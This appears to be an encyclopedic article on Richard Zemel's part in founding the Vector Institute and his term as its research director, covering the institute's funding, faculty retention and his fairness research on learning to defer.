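# Richard Zemel as Co-founder and First Research Director of the Vector Institute

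## How the Vector Institute was founded, and Zemel's part in it

The Vector Institute is a non-profit centre in downtown Toronto for research in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The federal government, the province of Ontario and a few dozen companies fund it. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-founded the institute and was its research director from its launch in March 2017 until about 2021.

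Zemel earned his doctorate at Toronto in 1994, returned to the university in 2000 and became a full professor in 2009. He helped build one of the world's leading machine learning groups there, according to the University of Toronto's *Richard Zemel receives 2023 CAIAC Lifetime Achievement Award*. Much of his research is on representation learning, which means training a neural network to find a useful description of raw data, usually without labels. His doctoral work was on the autoencoder, a network trained to predict its own input. From about 2012 he also worked on fairness, or preventing discrimination by programs that classify people. By 2017 he was a senior fellow of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, through which Vector would soon receive its federal money.

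### The problem in Toronto

The founders complained that American companies were hiring away people Toronto had trained in deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Toronto was strong in the field because Geoffrey Hinton had kept working on these networks through long periods when most researchers had given them up. By the early 2010s the networks worked, and large companies wanted the few people who understood them. *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022), a history written for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic, describes how Google bought DNNresearch, the company of Hinton and two researchers from his lab, after a US$44 million bidding war with Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Hinton then split his time between Google and the university, and many former students left.

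Salaries explain much of this. A doctoral student of Brendan Frey, a Toronto engineering professor who had worked with Hinton since the 1990s, went straight to Google for about a million dollars a year, half of it in stock. In a 2017 interview, R&D Magazine's *Why Canada Is Becoming a Hub for A.I. Research*, Zemel said that Toronto graduates were leading or staffing laboratories at DeepMind, OpenAI, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. He added that Canada lacked the "ecosystem" to keep them and that its firms invested less in research than foreign ones.

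Ajay Agrawal, who founded a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school, said in the university's *Vector Institute* in the week of the launch that however many people Canada trained, it would lose them unless local employers paid competitively and offered interesting work. So the institute planned to pay for professors and students, and also to try to make Canadian companies places where those students might want to work.

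### From the weekly meetings to the launch

Hinton and other Toronto researchers had tried to create something like Vector before, but "no one cared", Jordan Jacobs told Balakrishnan. Jacobs ran a Toronto start-up, Layer 6 AI, with Tomi Poutanen, a former student of Hinton's. In 2016 the group tried again, meeting every week across the hall from Hinton's office. Frey and his colleagues had a nearby model in the Perimeter Institute, an independent centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario.

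In July 2016 Frey took the case to about 30 executives, many from banks and insurers. A networking group had gathered them on the dock of a lakeside cottage owned by Don Walker, the chief executive of the car-parts maker Magna. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau also attended. Frey mainly argued that the sums companies had been suggesting over lunch were far too low, and he used his own student's pay at Google to show why.

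In October the campaign found a fundraiser in Ed Clark, the retired chief executive of TD, one of Canada's largest banks, who was advising Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne. Clark had gone to a machine learning conference at the university's business school because, he later said, he thought he should learn about the subject. Poutanen approached him there and asked whether he and Jacobs could visit him. As Clark retold it in the Vector Institute's first annual report, *Welcoming AI Home* (2018), their pitch was that AI would change the economy as electricity had, that Toronto had the research, and that many of its best people had already moved to the United States. One meeting persuaded him. Within a week, by Balakrishnan's account, Jacobs was making the case to the Ontario government, and Clark was calling the heads of large companies to tell them they had to sponsor the institute.

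The campaign went public in January 2017. On the 7th, The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, ran an opinion piece calling for an AI institute in Toronto. Two days later, a short University of Toronto notice, *Artificial intelligence is the future, and Canada can seize it* (2017), credited Zemel and Hinton as contributors. This seems to be the earliest dated record of Zemel's involvement in the campaign.

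Within the week, Jonathan Schaeffer, dean of science at the University of Alberta, objected in a letter to the same newspaper, *Artificial intelligence in Canada* (Schaeffer, 2017). He asked why anyone would pass over the centres that already existed. Alberta stood third in the world in the ranking he cited, with Toronto seventh, and Ottawa had recently put $93 million into machine learning at the Université de Montréal. He also quoted the authors' complaint that Toronto's researchers were scattered over many departments in buildings already full. He thought this was a University of Toronto problem and that solving it would do little for the country. Schaeffer had his own interest in the matter, but his criticism was fair, and the federal plan that followed did not have the fault he described.

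According to Clark, Ontario committed money first and the federal government followed. The institute launched on 30 March 2017 at MaRS, an innovation centre in downtown Toronto, with the premier, the federal finance minister and the mayor present. It was then a legal entity on paper with eight researchers, and its future offices were bare concrete and ductwork, although the institute announced in its news release that it had opened its doors that day. Staff and professors moved into the offices the following January.

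### The federal strategy behind it

The federal share came from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the government announced in its 2017 budget with $125 million over five years. (Sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The government put CIFAR in charge of the programme. CIFAR was a natural choice because it had funded research on neural networks for years, and Hinton named both it and the federal science council among the funders whose support had led to the field's breakthroughs. The money went to three institutes: Vector, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton. In return, according to Smith (2017), they were to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students.

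The strategy's main tool was the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a long-term funded research post meant to bring researchers to Canada or keep them there. The strategy also supported graduate training, national activities for chair-holders and their students, and the institutes' core work. CIFAR appointed Elissa Strome as the programme's executive director and also appointed an international scientific advisory board, according to CIFAR's *Convening Great Minds* (2018).

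Jacobs told Henderson (2017), in *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada's bid*, that the idea for the federal strategy came from Vector, when Ottawa was looking for a way to support AI. The timing fits, since the Toronto group was lobbying months before the budget. But Jacobs was promoting his own project, Montreal already had its large federal grant, and the January article, at least as Schaeffer quoted it, had not asked for a plan for three cities. Vector's founders probably helped bring the strategy about, but it is less likely that they were its only source.

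Ottawa renewed the strategy in 2021 with $443 million over ten years, including $60 million for the three institutes, $20 million of which was for Vector. In June 2026 it issued a much broader plan, AI for All. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) puts the plan's spending at $2.3 billion. According to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), the plan keeps the three institutes, pays for roughly 70 more CIFAR chair appointments, and provides $130 million for turning AI research into businesses.

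### What the backers promised

Vector launched with funding commitments from three sources. Ontario committed $50 million. The federal finance minister, Bill Morneau, put Vector's share of the $125 million at $40 million to $50 million, according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched*. More than 30 companies together promised over $80 million over ten years.

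The corporate sum can be checked against the list of sponsors in the Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017):

| Tier | Sponsors at launch | Commitment from each |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 11, among them Google, Nvidia, RBC, TD and Shopify | $5 million |
| Gold | 11, among them Air Canada, Deloitte and Sun Life | $2.5 million |
| Silver | 2, EllisDon and Linamar | $500,000 |
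| Bronze | 8, mostly start-ups | $20,000 a year, renewable |

The top three tiers come to $83.5 million, about two-thirds of it from the platinum group. The bronze sponsors add little to the total, but they include Layer 6 AI, the company of Poutanen and Jacobs, and Frey's Deep Genomics, so some of the people asking for money also gave a small amount through their companies.

Later accounts often put Vector's funding at $135 million, which is less than these promises mainly because it covers only the first five years. The institute put the sponsors' share of that at about one-third, or some $45 million. Together with Ontario's $50 million and the lower federal figure of $40 million, that makes $135 million. This breakdown is a reconstruction, since the institute did not publish one, but it agrees with Clark's remark that the companies had roughly matched each of the two governments. It also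 fits the original sponsorship agreements, which ran for five years with an option to renew, so half of the ten-year total was not firm in 2017. Later, 24 of the 26 paying sponsors then eligible renewed, for about $40 million.

Larger totals also circulated in 2017. In June, Henderson reported nearly $100 million in public money and close to $90 million from 34 companies, figures that count all ten years of sponsorship. Ontario probably also gave a further grant. Hinton's slides for a talk at the university list about $20 million from the province for training, on top of the $50 million. Balakrishnan writes that Ontario allotted $30 million in 2017 and cut it to $10 million in 2019, and puts the province's total at $60 million, including a $50 million grant. Most likely, the founding $50 million survived and the cut fell on the training money, though Hinton and Balakrishnan give different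 amounts for the training money.

In his slides, Hinton described the companies' money as coming "with almost no strings attached". Clark told Balakrishnan more bluntly that doing something good for Canada motivates an executive only up to a point, after which the question is what the company gets out of it. The companies got access to researchers and graduates, at a time when few Canadian companies could afford a team of their own. The founders also hoped that foreign companies would open laboratories in Toronto, so that researchers could work for them and keep their university posts, as Hinton already did with Google.

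The institute was meant to stop American companies from draining Toronto of talent, yet it took $5 million each from Google and Nvidia. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer who is not related to Geoffrey Hinton, has called Vector a publicly funded "skunkworks" for foreign technology companies. The institute replied that sponsors get no rights to what its researchers invent, and that several of the companies he listed had never been sponsors. This answers the concern about patents better than the concern about talent, because every sponsor, including the foreign ones, was paying partly for easier hiring. The founders were betting that a graduate who joins Google in Toronto is worth more to the city than one who joins Google in California. That seems right, though it only partly answers the concern about talent.

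### Who counts as a founder

Lists of the institute's founders disagree, and Zemel is on some but not others. In its 2018 annual report, the Vector Institute named eight founding researchers: Hinton, Zemel, Frey, David Duvenaud, Sanja Fidler, Roger Grosse, Daniel Roy and Raquel Urtasun. The same report has a photograph of "the team behind the creation" of the institute, which shows all of these researchers except Roy, along with Clark, Jacobs and Poutanen. *The Vector Effect*, from Toronto Global, the agency that promotes the region to investors, has the same photograph with the caption "founding members". Wikipedia's article on the institute names only Frey, Hinton and Urtasun.

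That short list may just reflect who got publicity at the launch. Robinson wrote in *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for the university's alumni magazine at the time, that a team of Toronto researchers had helped create Vector. The researchers who appear in the piece are Hinton, Urtasun and Frey. At the launch, Urtasun and Fidler showed their work to the politicians, Frey's company gave a demonstration, and Hinton lectured. The institute's news release that day does not mention Zemel, even as research director. He was also not on the first board of directors, which Clark chaired and Jacobs sat on.

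Balakrishnan's history, the fullest there is, does little to correct this. She spoke to more than a dozen people over 15 months, and her account includes the views of Frey, Jacobs, Poutanen, Clark, Urtasun, Fidler and Hinton. It mentions Zemel in only part of one sentence, as an example of the professors who, with the university's president, helped with the institute's inception.

The best evidence for a larger role is a single slide in Hinton's *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. Hinton says there that Poutanen, Jacobs and Zemel "decided to raise money for an independent machine learning institute", and then recruited Clark and other machine learning professors at the university to help. The slides are undated, but they are on the website of the university's governing council, and the University of Toronto's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Governing Council of October 26,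 2017* (2017) list Hinton as present. He probably showed them that day, about seven months after the launch.

Hinton's account deserves considerable weight because he was in the middle of the events, spoke soon afterwards to an audience that included people who knew the story, and credited three others when he could easily have kept some of the credit for himself. On his account, Zemel was the only professor among the three people who started the fundraising, which is a much larger role than helping with the inception. But the account is only one bullet point, and Hinton did not say when the three made their decision or what Zemel did about it afterwards. It is also unclear how the slide fits with Frey's pitch on the dock in July, three months before anyone approached Clark. Perhaps Frey was already one of the recruited professors by then, or perhaps several people were pushing the same idea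 at once. Clark leaned towards the second explanation, writing that many could claim to have thought of Vector and that the idea had "germinated with a number of scientists".

Zemel seems to have published no account of those months. The closest thing is his remark in the R&D Magazine interview that in creating Vector it had been "very important to me and the team" to build in flexibility, so that researchers would not have to choose between a university and a company. That puts him among the people who designed the institute, but not at any particular meeting or negotiation. Witnesses described Frey's afternoon on the dock and Poutanen's approach to Clark, but there is no comparable account of Zemel before the launch. The first job that a colleague credited to him by name was recruiting the professors, which Clark said Zemel began with advice from Hinton and others.

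## Building the faculty: Zemel as research director, 2017 to 2021

Recruiting was most of Zemel's job at first. When the Vector Institute (2017) announced ten new professors that October, he said that building a "talented, collaborative team" had been his top priority since the launch, which fits Clark's account.

The institute seems never to have published a description of the research director's post, so its scope has to be inferred from how the leaders divided the work. Hinton, the chief scientific advisor, gave advice and lent his reputation. Alan Veerman, the chief operating officer, built up the staff. Vector had no chief executive for its first nine months, until Garth Gibson, a Canadian who had made his career at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived in January 2018. Gibson wrote in the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) that when he arrived, Hinton and Zemel were in their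 posts and the institute had assembled a small group of professors, and that the next step was to build a much bigger community.

Zemel soon had two associate research directors to help him. Anna Goldenberg, a scientist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was responsible for health, and David Fleet, who works on computer vision, was responsible for industry. Zemel also sat on the leadership team. His successor, Graham Taylor, later described the research director's job as representing the institute's researchers on that team.

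Any single hire is harder to credit to Zemel, because universities employed most of the professors and an international committee reviewed the candidates for CIFAR chairs. He could try to recruit people and argue for them, but he could not appoint them alone. Neither Clark nor Gibson named a professor Zemel had brought in.

### Two appointments

In U of T News' *Where is AI headed in 2018?*, Zemel said professors would keep their posts at the institute's main university and hold a second appointment at Vector, moving between the two. They would still teach and give talks on campus, while many of their students would have their main desks at Vector. About 90 full-time people, including students and postdoctoral researchers, were about to move in, though some had worried there would be too few.

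Veerman described more of the terms in IT World Canada's *Toronto's Vector Institute expands its AI mission as it finishes assembling team*. Vector would top up a university professor's pay. A researcher who cared less for teaching could be legally employed by Vector and hold a second appointment at a university to supervise graduate students. Either could also work on a start-up. Veerman presented this as a middle way, since a university paid too little, a corporate laboratory tied a researcher to one company, and a start-up might fail. Even so, he said the institute's biggest hurdle was persuading well-known researchers to come. Its recruiters talked about Canada's high standard of living, Canadian companies' data, and political instability in the United States and Britain.

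Vector also offered researchers computing power. Sanja Fidler, one of the founding researchers, told Balakrishnan that academics at the university had been "starving" for servers. Vector bought graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, and shared them among its members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donated nearly US$500,000 of computing time for the rush before conference deadlines. By spring 2019 nearly 200 people were using the offices every week, and the institute had taken 30 per cent more space.

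Zemel told U of T News that top people all over Europe had asked him how Toronto had done it and said, "We want to copy you." He was promoting the institute, but the interest was real. In 2019 Vector listed delegations from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and several other countries. But the model had barely started, and it would be years before anyone could say whether it kept people in Canada.

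### How the faculty grew

Vector has two grades of professor. Faculty Members are the core group, and Faculty Affiliates are a wider circle, mostly at other Ontario universities and hospitals, who serve two-year terms. The institute's annual reports, up to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), give these numbers:

| Date | Faculty Members | Faculty Affiliates | Whole research community |
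|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 8 founding researchers | none yet | 8 |
| Mid-2018 | 21 | 63 | over 220 |
| March 2019 | 26 | 62 | over 320 |
| March 2021 | about 35 | about 101 | 617 |
| March 2026 | 57 | 136 | 1,488 |

The 2021 split between Faculty Members and affiliates is a reconstruction. The Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) gives a combined total of 136 professors. It also mentions 72 affiliates appointed or renewed that December and 29 more still serving their terms, which leaves about 35 Faculty Members. The 617 also include 90 undergraduates, a group that does not appear in the 2018 and 2019 breakdowns.

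The core faculty grew by about two-thirds between mid-2018 and March 2021, while the whole community nearly tripled. Most of the added people were students and affiliates. The affiliates generally had jobs in Ontario already, so their number is weak evidence about the brain drain. But at least ten of the 14 Faculty Members who joined in 2025-26 had been affiliates by 2021. One of them, Hassan Ashtiani, first came in 2018 through a scheme for young researchers and then became a professor at McMaster University.

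Even the early growth of the core faculty came only partly from outside Ontario. The 21 Faculty Members of 2018 included all the founders except Hinton, seven people in total, and 14 who had joined them. In its first annual report, the Vector Institute counted six of the 14 among the researchers already in Ontario. The other eight included Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who moved his chemistry laboratory from Harvard, and Murat Erdogdu, who came from Microsoft's research laboratory in New England.

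Marzyeh Ghassemi, also part of this group, joined in July 2018 after a doctorate at MIT. She used machine learning to predict what patients in intensive care would need, and had helped organise MIT's first Hacking Discrimination event. In the 2018 report, she and Zemel were the only Faculty Members with ethics among their research areas. Nicolas Papernot, who studies how to train models on private data without leaking it, had joined by March 2019 and became the institute's best-known researcher on security and privacy. Toniann Pitassi, a complexity theorist who also works on definitions of fairness, joined that autumn.

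Vector's health hiring added a hospital to the double appointment. Vector and a Toronto hospital network, with its cardiac centre, jointly searched for a lead AI scientist who would also hold a university post, and Bo Wang got the job.

### Zemel's chairs and Ontario's cut

Zemel had his own research funding in these years. In 2018 he received an Industrial Research Chair in Machine Learning from NSERC, the federal council for science and engineering research. He received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2020-21. By then 30 of his Vector colleagues had received one, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report* (2020). He may have needed it less while he held the NSERC chair.

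Ontario's support for the institute was less steady. By Balakrishnan's account, the province cut one allotment from $30 million to $10 million in 2019. This allotment was almost certainly separate from the founding $50 million. In its 2019 report, the Vector Institute counted the province's money for setting up and running the institute as part of its $135 million, and listed a further $10 million from the same ministry for expanding master's programmes in AI, attracting students to them and finding internships. That $10 million matches the amount left after the cut, so the cut fell on the training of master's students.

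Vector's accounts show about $10.3 million of Ontario revenue in each of the years ending March 2020 and March 2021. This only weakly confirms that the founding grant survived, because the institute received some grants early and recorded them as revenue later. Enrolment in AI master's programmes nevertheless kept growing, from about 700 students in early 2019 to over 1,000 a year later.

### Zemel leaves

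Zemel left for Columbia University in New York in 2021. Vector's report for the year to March 2021 still lists him as research director, but Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, was interim director by that August. Zemel's directorship therefore ended between spring and late summer, after a little more than four years. Taylor served as interim director for about a year before the institute gave him the post outright (Vector Institute, *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director*, 2022).

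Graham Taylor's term ran from 2021 to 2023, according to his profile at Creative Destruction Lab, the University of Toronto's start-up programme. Daniel Roy, a statistician and one of the founding researchers, became co-director, apparently in autumn 2023. The Vector Institute later quoted Roy as research director, and he seems to be the latest to hold the post.

Zemel has remained affiliated with Vector. The 2025-26 report still lists him as a Faculty Member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair. This seems odd, since the chairs exist to bring researchers to Canada or keep them there. Perhaps he has kept students or a part-time role in Toronto.

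### Did the people stay?

The Vector Institute was founded to stop the drain of researchers to the United States, but its first research director left for an American university. The faculty lists give broader evidence about retention than one departure. Of the 21 Faculty Members in mid-2018, 14 were still Faculty Members in 2026, three had become affiliates, and four, including Ghassemi, were on neither list.

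Vector seems to have been much better at keeping established Ontario researchers than the people it brought in. Of the 13 people it had described as Ontario-based talent, 12 were still Faculty Members. Of the eight it had presented as newly attracted, only Aspuru-Guzik and Erdogdu were. Three of the other six had Vector as their main institution, so the second of Veerman's two arrangements may have been less durable. The numbers are small, and several of the eight were at the start of their careers, when people move most. The lists also overstate how many people stayed, since the 2026 one includes Zemel himself.

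The institute reports a more flattering figure for students. Glenda Crisp, its current chief executive, wrote in the 2025-26 report that 91 per cent of "Vector-trained AI graduates" build their careers in Ontario. The same report also states this more narrowly, as 91 per cent of *employed* graduates remaining in the province. These graduates completed master's programmes that universities run and Vector recognises. Their retention is good news for Ontario employers, but it does not show whether Ontario kept the people the founders worried about losing, such as Frey's doctoral student who went to Google.

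### Who got the benefit?

Jim Hinton, the lawyer who called Vector a "skunkworks" for foreign technology firms, complained that people could stay in Toronto and still do work that mainly enriched companies elsewhere. He had studied the intellectual property filings of Vector's researchers since 2017, and he told Balakrishnan that they suggested a "non-existent impact on commercialization". He said most of the benefit went to companies such as Uber, Google, Nvidia and Huawei, which already had the strongest patents and data. He wanted Canada to support its own young companies instead.

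Vector answered that it, not its sponsors, owned inventions made there, and that its agreement with Uber had ended when Uber closed its Canadian research operations. Even if both statements are true, they do not address his main point. Under the Vector model, a professor could also run a company's laboratory, as Raquel Urtasun did for Uber and Fidler did for Nvidia. The company presumably owned whatever they invented in those jobs, and Vector's ownership rules did not apply.

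The best reply to Jim Hinton is the Canadian companies that followed. Urtasun, who had persuaded Uber to put her laboratory in Toronto, founded Waabi, a Canadian company that makes self-driving trucks, in 2021. Aidan Gomez, who had spent time around Geoffrey Hinton's group as an undergraduate, came back from Oxford and built Cohere, a language-model company that had more than half its staff in Toronto in 2022. In October 2026 The Logic reported that Ottawa would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, and that the company's valuation had reached $35.7 billion. Gomez told Balakrishnan that he had watched Vector bring back professors and students who had left. He might have returned anyway, and Geoffrey Hinton and Urtasun are not neutral judges of what Vector achieved, since both put their own money into Cohere. But Waabi and Cohere are large Canadian companies with ties to the institute, and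 a count of patents would mostly miss them.

Researchers across Canada filed for 66 AI patents in the year to March 2022, and Canadian inventors were granted 257 in 2025-26. These figures show little, because they compare applications with grants and cover the whole country. Vector has said that much of AI rests on mathematical formulas, which nobody can patent, and that companies increasingly prefer to keep their methods secret.

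It is also unclear how much established Canadian companies gained, although helping them was a large part of the case for public money. Private investment in Ontario's AI companies rose by half in 2025-26, to $3.9 billion, but spending on AI research and development in the province, together with outside research funding, fell by 23 per cent to $796 million. In 2022 Clark, who had persuaded many of the sponsors to pay, told Balakrishnan that TD and RBC had built strong groups but that the companies in general "aren't there yet."

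## Fairness and trustworthy AI in Vector's research

When Vector launched in March 2017, Zemel told the Toronto Star that it was creating an ethics working group and that a privacy policy was still to come. In its news release, Vector wrote about talent, growth and getting companies to adopt AI, but not about ethics, fairness or privacy. It aimed to produce more deep learning graduates than any other institution and to drive an AI "super cluster".

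The working group is hard to trace after that. The Vector Institute did not mention it in its first annual report, which covers the period to July 2018 and is detailed enough to name the people who ran the weekly research meetings. Perhaps the group met informally, or other projects absorbed its work. Vector required universities that wanted its recognition for a master's programme to teach the ethics and social effects of AI, and by March 2019 it was working with banks and financial regulators on the fairness of the banks' models. But it did not credit the working group with either.

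The Vector Institute did publish a *Privacy Policy*, though it is unclear when. It covers information such as the names and mailing addresses that the institute collects to issue access cards. If Zemel was thinking of medical records, which Vector's researchers wanted to study, a policy took longer. In its *Three-year Strategy 2020-23*, the institute was still promising to help develop a framework for governing health data.

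In the same strategy, the institute said its founders had held four convictions, including that a credible Canadian institution could lead in giving guidance on the responsible use of AI. The launch release does not support this account of the founders' views, but Zemel's remark to the Star supports it in his own case.

### A social question and a technical one

In an interview with U of T News about the year ahead in 2018, Zemel said fairness was both a technical and an ethical issue. Society has to define fairness, he explained, and researchers then have to turn that definition into a mathematical statement they can use to train a model. He said the field was growing quickly, from two or three papers a year at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to 20 in 2017.

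Zemel described the same division of labour in Vector's own work. In IT World Canada's *Holding AI accountable*, from about spring 2018, he said the institute was not ready to issue standards but was developing metrics for how biased, fair or private a system is. He said the public would then have to discuss how much bias was acceptable.

In a talk at the university in February 2018, *Ensuring Fair and Responsible Automated Decisions*, Zemel explained that preventing racial bias by hiding each person's race from a model is technically difficult because other attributes may be correlated with race. For example, a lender may withhold applicants' race from its model but still include their postal codes.

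Training data can also carry bias. In *Predict responsibly*, a University of Toronto article about his research, Zemel said that a model trained on past loan approvals or prison sentences will pick up the biases in those decisions. He and his colleagues worked on this problem through what CIFAR calls fairness-aware causal modelling, in which a model learns how past decisions biased the data.

Work on fairness also involves choosing a definition. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, while group fairness requires that a measure such as the error rate be balanced between groups. Zemel discussed both in the December 2018 TWIML podcast episode *Approaches to Fairness in Machine Learning with Richard Zemel*. He also explained them in *Respect AI*, an interview for RBC Borealis, the research arm of the bank RBC.

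Suppose two people from different ethnic groups apply for the same loan, with the same income, debts and repayment record. Individual fairness requires the bank to give them the same answer. To check group fairness, the bank has to look at many applicants together. If it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of reliable borrowers in one group, it should wrongly refuse about 10 per cent in the other.

A bank can satisfy group fairness but fail individual fairness. If it refuses too many reliable borrowers in one group, it could balance the rates by refusing some reliable borrowers in the other group at random. Nearly identical people would then get different answers. Individual fairness also has a weakness, since somebody must decide which differences between people matter.

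Zemel told RBC Borealis that several measures of fairness are equally valid, each with its own assumptions, and that he expected the field to move towards using a panel of them. He also wanted social scientists involved, because even the definition of a group is disputed.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, a paper from Vector's first year, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) formulated a fairness problem mathematically. They considered what a model should do when it is unsure and a person is available to decide instead. David Madras was Zemel's doctoral student, and Toniann Pitassi was a Toronto colleague who had not yet joined Vector's faculty.

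Researchers already had a method called rejection learning, in which a model may pass on a case but pays a fixed penalty each time. The penalty stops the model from passing on everything. But it is the same whether the person who takes over is an expert or a bigot, and Madras and colleagues thought this was a mistake. In their method, learning to defer, the cost of passing on a case is the error that the person would make on it. In slightly simplified notation, the model learns to minimise

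$$L = \sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell(Y_i, M_i) + s_i\,\ell(Y_i, D_i)\right]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the true outcome in case $i$, $M_i$ is the model's prediction, $D_i$ is the person's decision, and $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction or decision is. The switch $s_i$ is 0 when the model predicts and 1 when it defers, so each case adds either the model's error or the person's. Rejection learning uses the same formula with a constant in place of $\ell(Y_i, D_i)$. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person's error is the same in every case, for instance if the person is never wrong.

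Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Deferring hard cases to a human reviewer can make a model's decisions more or less fair, depending on the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model errs on 10 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. Sixteen of B's errors fall among 40 hard cases, and a human reviewer would err on only 6 of those 40. If the model defers all 40, B's errors fall to 4 + 6 = 10, matching A's. But if the reviewer is biased against B and would err on 20 of the 40, deferring them raises B's errors to 4 + 20 = 24, which is worse than using the model alone.

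Rejection learning treats these two reviewers alike. If the penalty for passing is equivalent to 0.3 errors per case, passing on the 40 hard cases counts as 12 errors. The model would make 16 errors on them itself, so it passes them on whoever the reviewer is. Under learning to defer, passing them on counts as 6 errors with the good reviewer and 20 with the biased one, so the model defers to the good reviewer and keeps the cases from the biased one. Keeping them leaves B with 20 errors, so the original gap remains, but the reviewer does not widen it.

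To reduce a gap like that, Madras and colleagues added a second term to the formula that penalises differences between the groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. The term is based on a form of group fairness called equalised odds. It applies to the final decisions, whether the model or the person made them, and its weight determines how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness.

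### The experiments

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. COMPAS, released by the news organisation ProPublica, covers American criminal defendants, and Heritage Health covers patients.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Whether a patient scores above zero on an index of other illnesses, which is related to the risk of death |
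| Groups compared | Black and non-black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Extra information for the decision-maker | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main medical condition |
| Error rate of the model alone | 29% | 21% |
| Error rate of the accurate decision-maker | 24% | 16% |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |

Real decisions by judges and doctors were hard to get, so the researchers used a second neural network to simulate the human decision-maker. They made three versions, each of which had access to the extra information that the model lacked. The first was accurate and did not account for fairness. They trained the second to be strongly biased by rewarding it for unequal error rates. They made the third inconsistent by flipping its answers with a probability of 30 per cent for one subgroup, which was younger defendants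 in COMPAS and men in the health data.

With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning, mostly because the model added fairness that the decision-maker lacked. Learning to defer also gave a better trade-off with the biased decision-maker. In that case, the model deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias, and also adjusted how much it deferred overall.

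The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the model deferred more often on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. Rejection learning never produced this combination. When Madras and colleagues split the records into four subgroups, the most accurate deferring models also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup.

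These results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence that it would help in a courtroom. In the COMPAS test, the simulated judge knew which defendants would go on to reoffend violently, which no real judge can know. A real judge's mistakes are also likely to be less regular than a network's, and so harder to learn. Madras told the University of Toronto in 2018 that the group had not yet applied the model to any specific use.

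The method also needs records of human decisions, and Zemel pointed out in the same article that the outcomes in those records can be biased or incomplete. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling decisions from many people, reasoning that people share common tendencies. That would help with a shortage of data, but a model could also learn a shared prejudice from the outcomes.

### An objection from inside the field

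Some researchers came to doubt that the field needed better formulas. Elliot Creager, a doctoral student at Toronto and Vector, reported their argument in *Mitigating bias in algorithmic decision-making calls for an interdisciplinary effort*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2021 conference session. The speakers included Moritz Hardt of Berkeley, who had written an early paper on individual fairness with Zemel, Pitassi and others in 2012.

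Hardt called researchers' emphasis on technical criteria an "unforced own goal". He said they had produced a large number of fairness criteria, many of which conflict. A company can therefore choose one that its product already meets. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk tool, did this when critics showed that the tool routinely scored black defendants as higher risk than white ones. It replied that the tool was well calibrated, meaning roughly that its risk scores matched how often people reoffended. As Madras and colleagues noted, a model cannot satisfy both calibration and equalised odds except in trivial cases, so Northpointe could cite the criterion its tool met.

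Zemel's panel of metrics is a partial solution, because a bad result is harder to hide among several published ones than to leave out. But someone still has to choose the metrics, and a company will prefer to choose them itself.

The other speaker, Deirdre Mulligan, also of Berkeley, warned that engineers' ways of thinking can crowd out legal and ethical ones. Creager gave the example of Harris County, Texas, where activists and lawyers won free transport and social services for poor defendants. These help people turn up for court whether or not anyone has predicted that they will. Learning to defer is a good way to decide whether a person or a model should make a prediction, but it assumes that a prediction is needed. In the courts, whether one is needed may be the more important question.

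### FAccT 2021

Zemel, Madeleine Clare Elish and William Isaac were the general co-chairs of the field's main meeting, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), in 2021. The organisers had planned to meet in Toronto but moved the conference online because of the pandemic. According to ACM FAccT (2021), they accepted 82 of 328 submissions (25%). The conference had received 162 submissions two years earlier. The programme covered computer science, law, social science and the humanities, and so brought together the kinds of people Zemel had said the subject needed.

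At the ACM FAccT Conference, Vector researchers presented two papers on the conflict between privacy and fairness. Both concern differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's record was in the data. The Vector Institute summarizes both papers in *Co-led by Vector Research Director Richard Zemel, ACM FAccT Conference* (2021).

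In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Vinith Suriyakumar, Nicolas Papernot, Anna Goldenberg and Marzyeh Ghassemi trained models on health data with differential privacy. The privacy protection sharply reduced accuracy, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. This is probably because the added noise most obscures patterns that appear in few records.

The other paper, *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?*, by Victoria Cheng, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and two others, tested whether adding artificial records could help when a dataset has too few people from some groups. Existing systems that generated those records with differential privacy could not keep the data useful, private and fair at the same time. Zemel was not an author of either paper, but both support his view that part of the problem is social, because a hospital that cannot have as much privacy, accuracy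 and fairness as it wants has to choose among them, and no formula determines the right choice.

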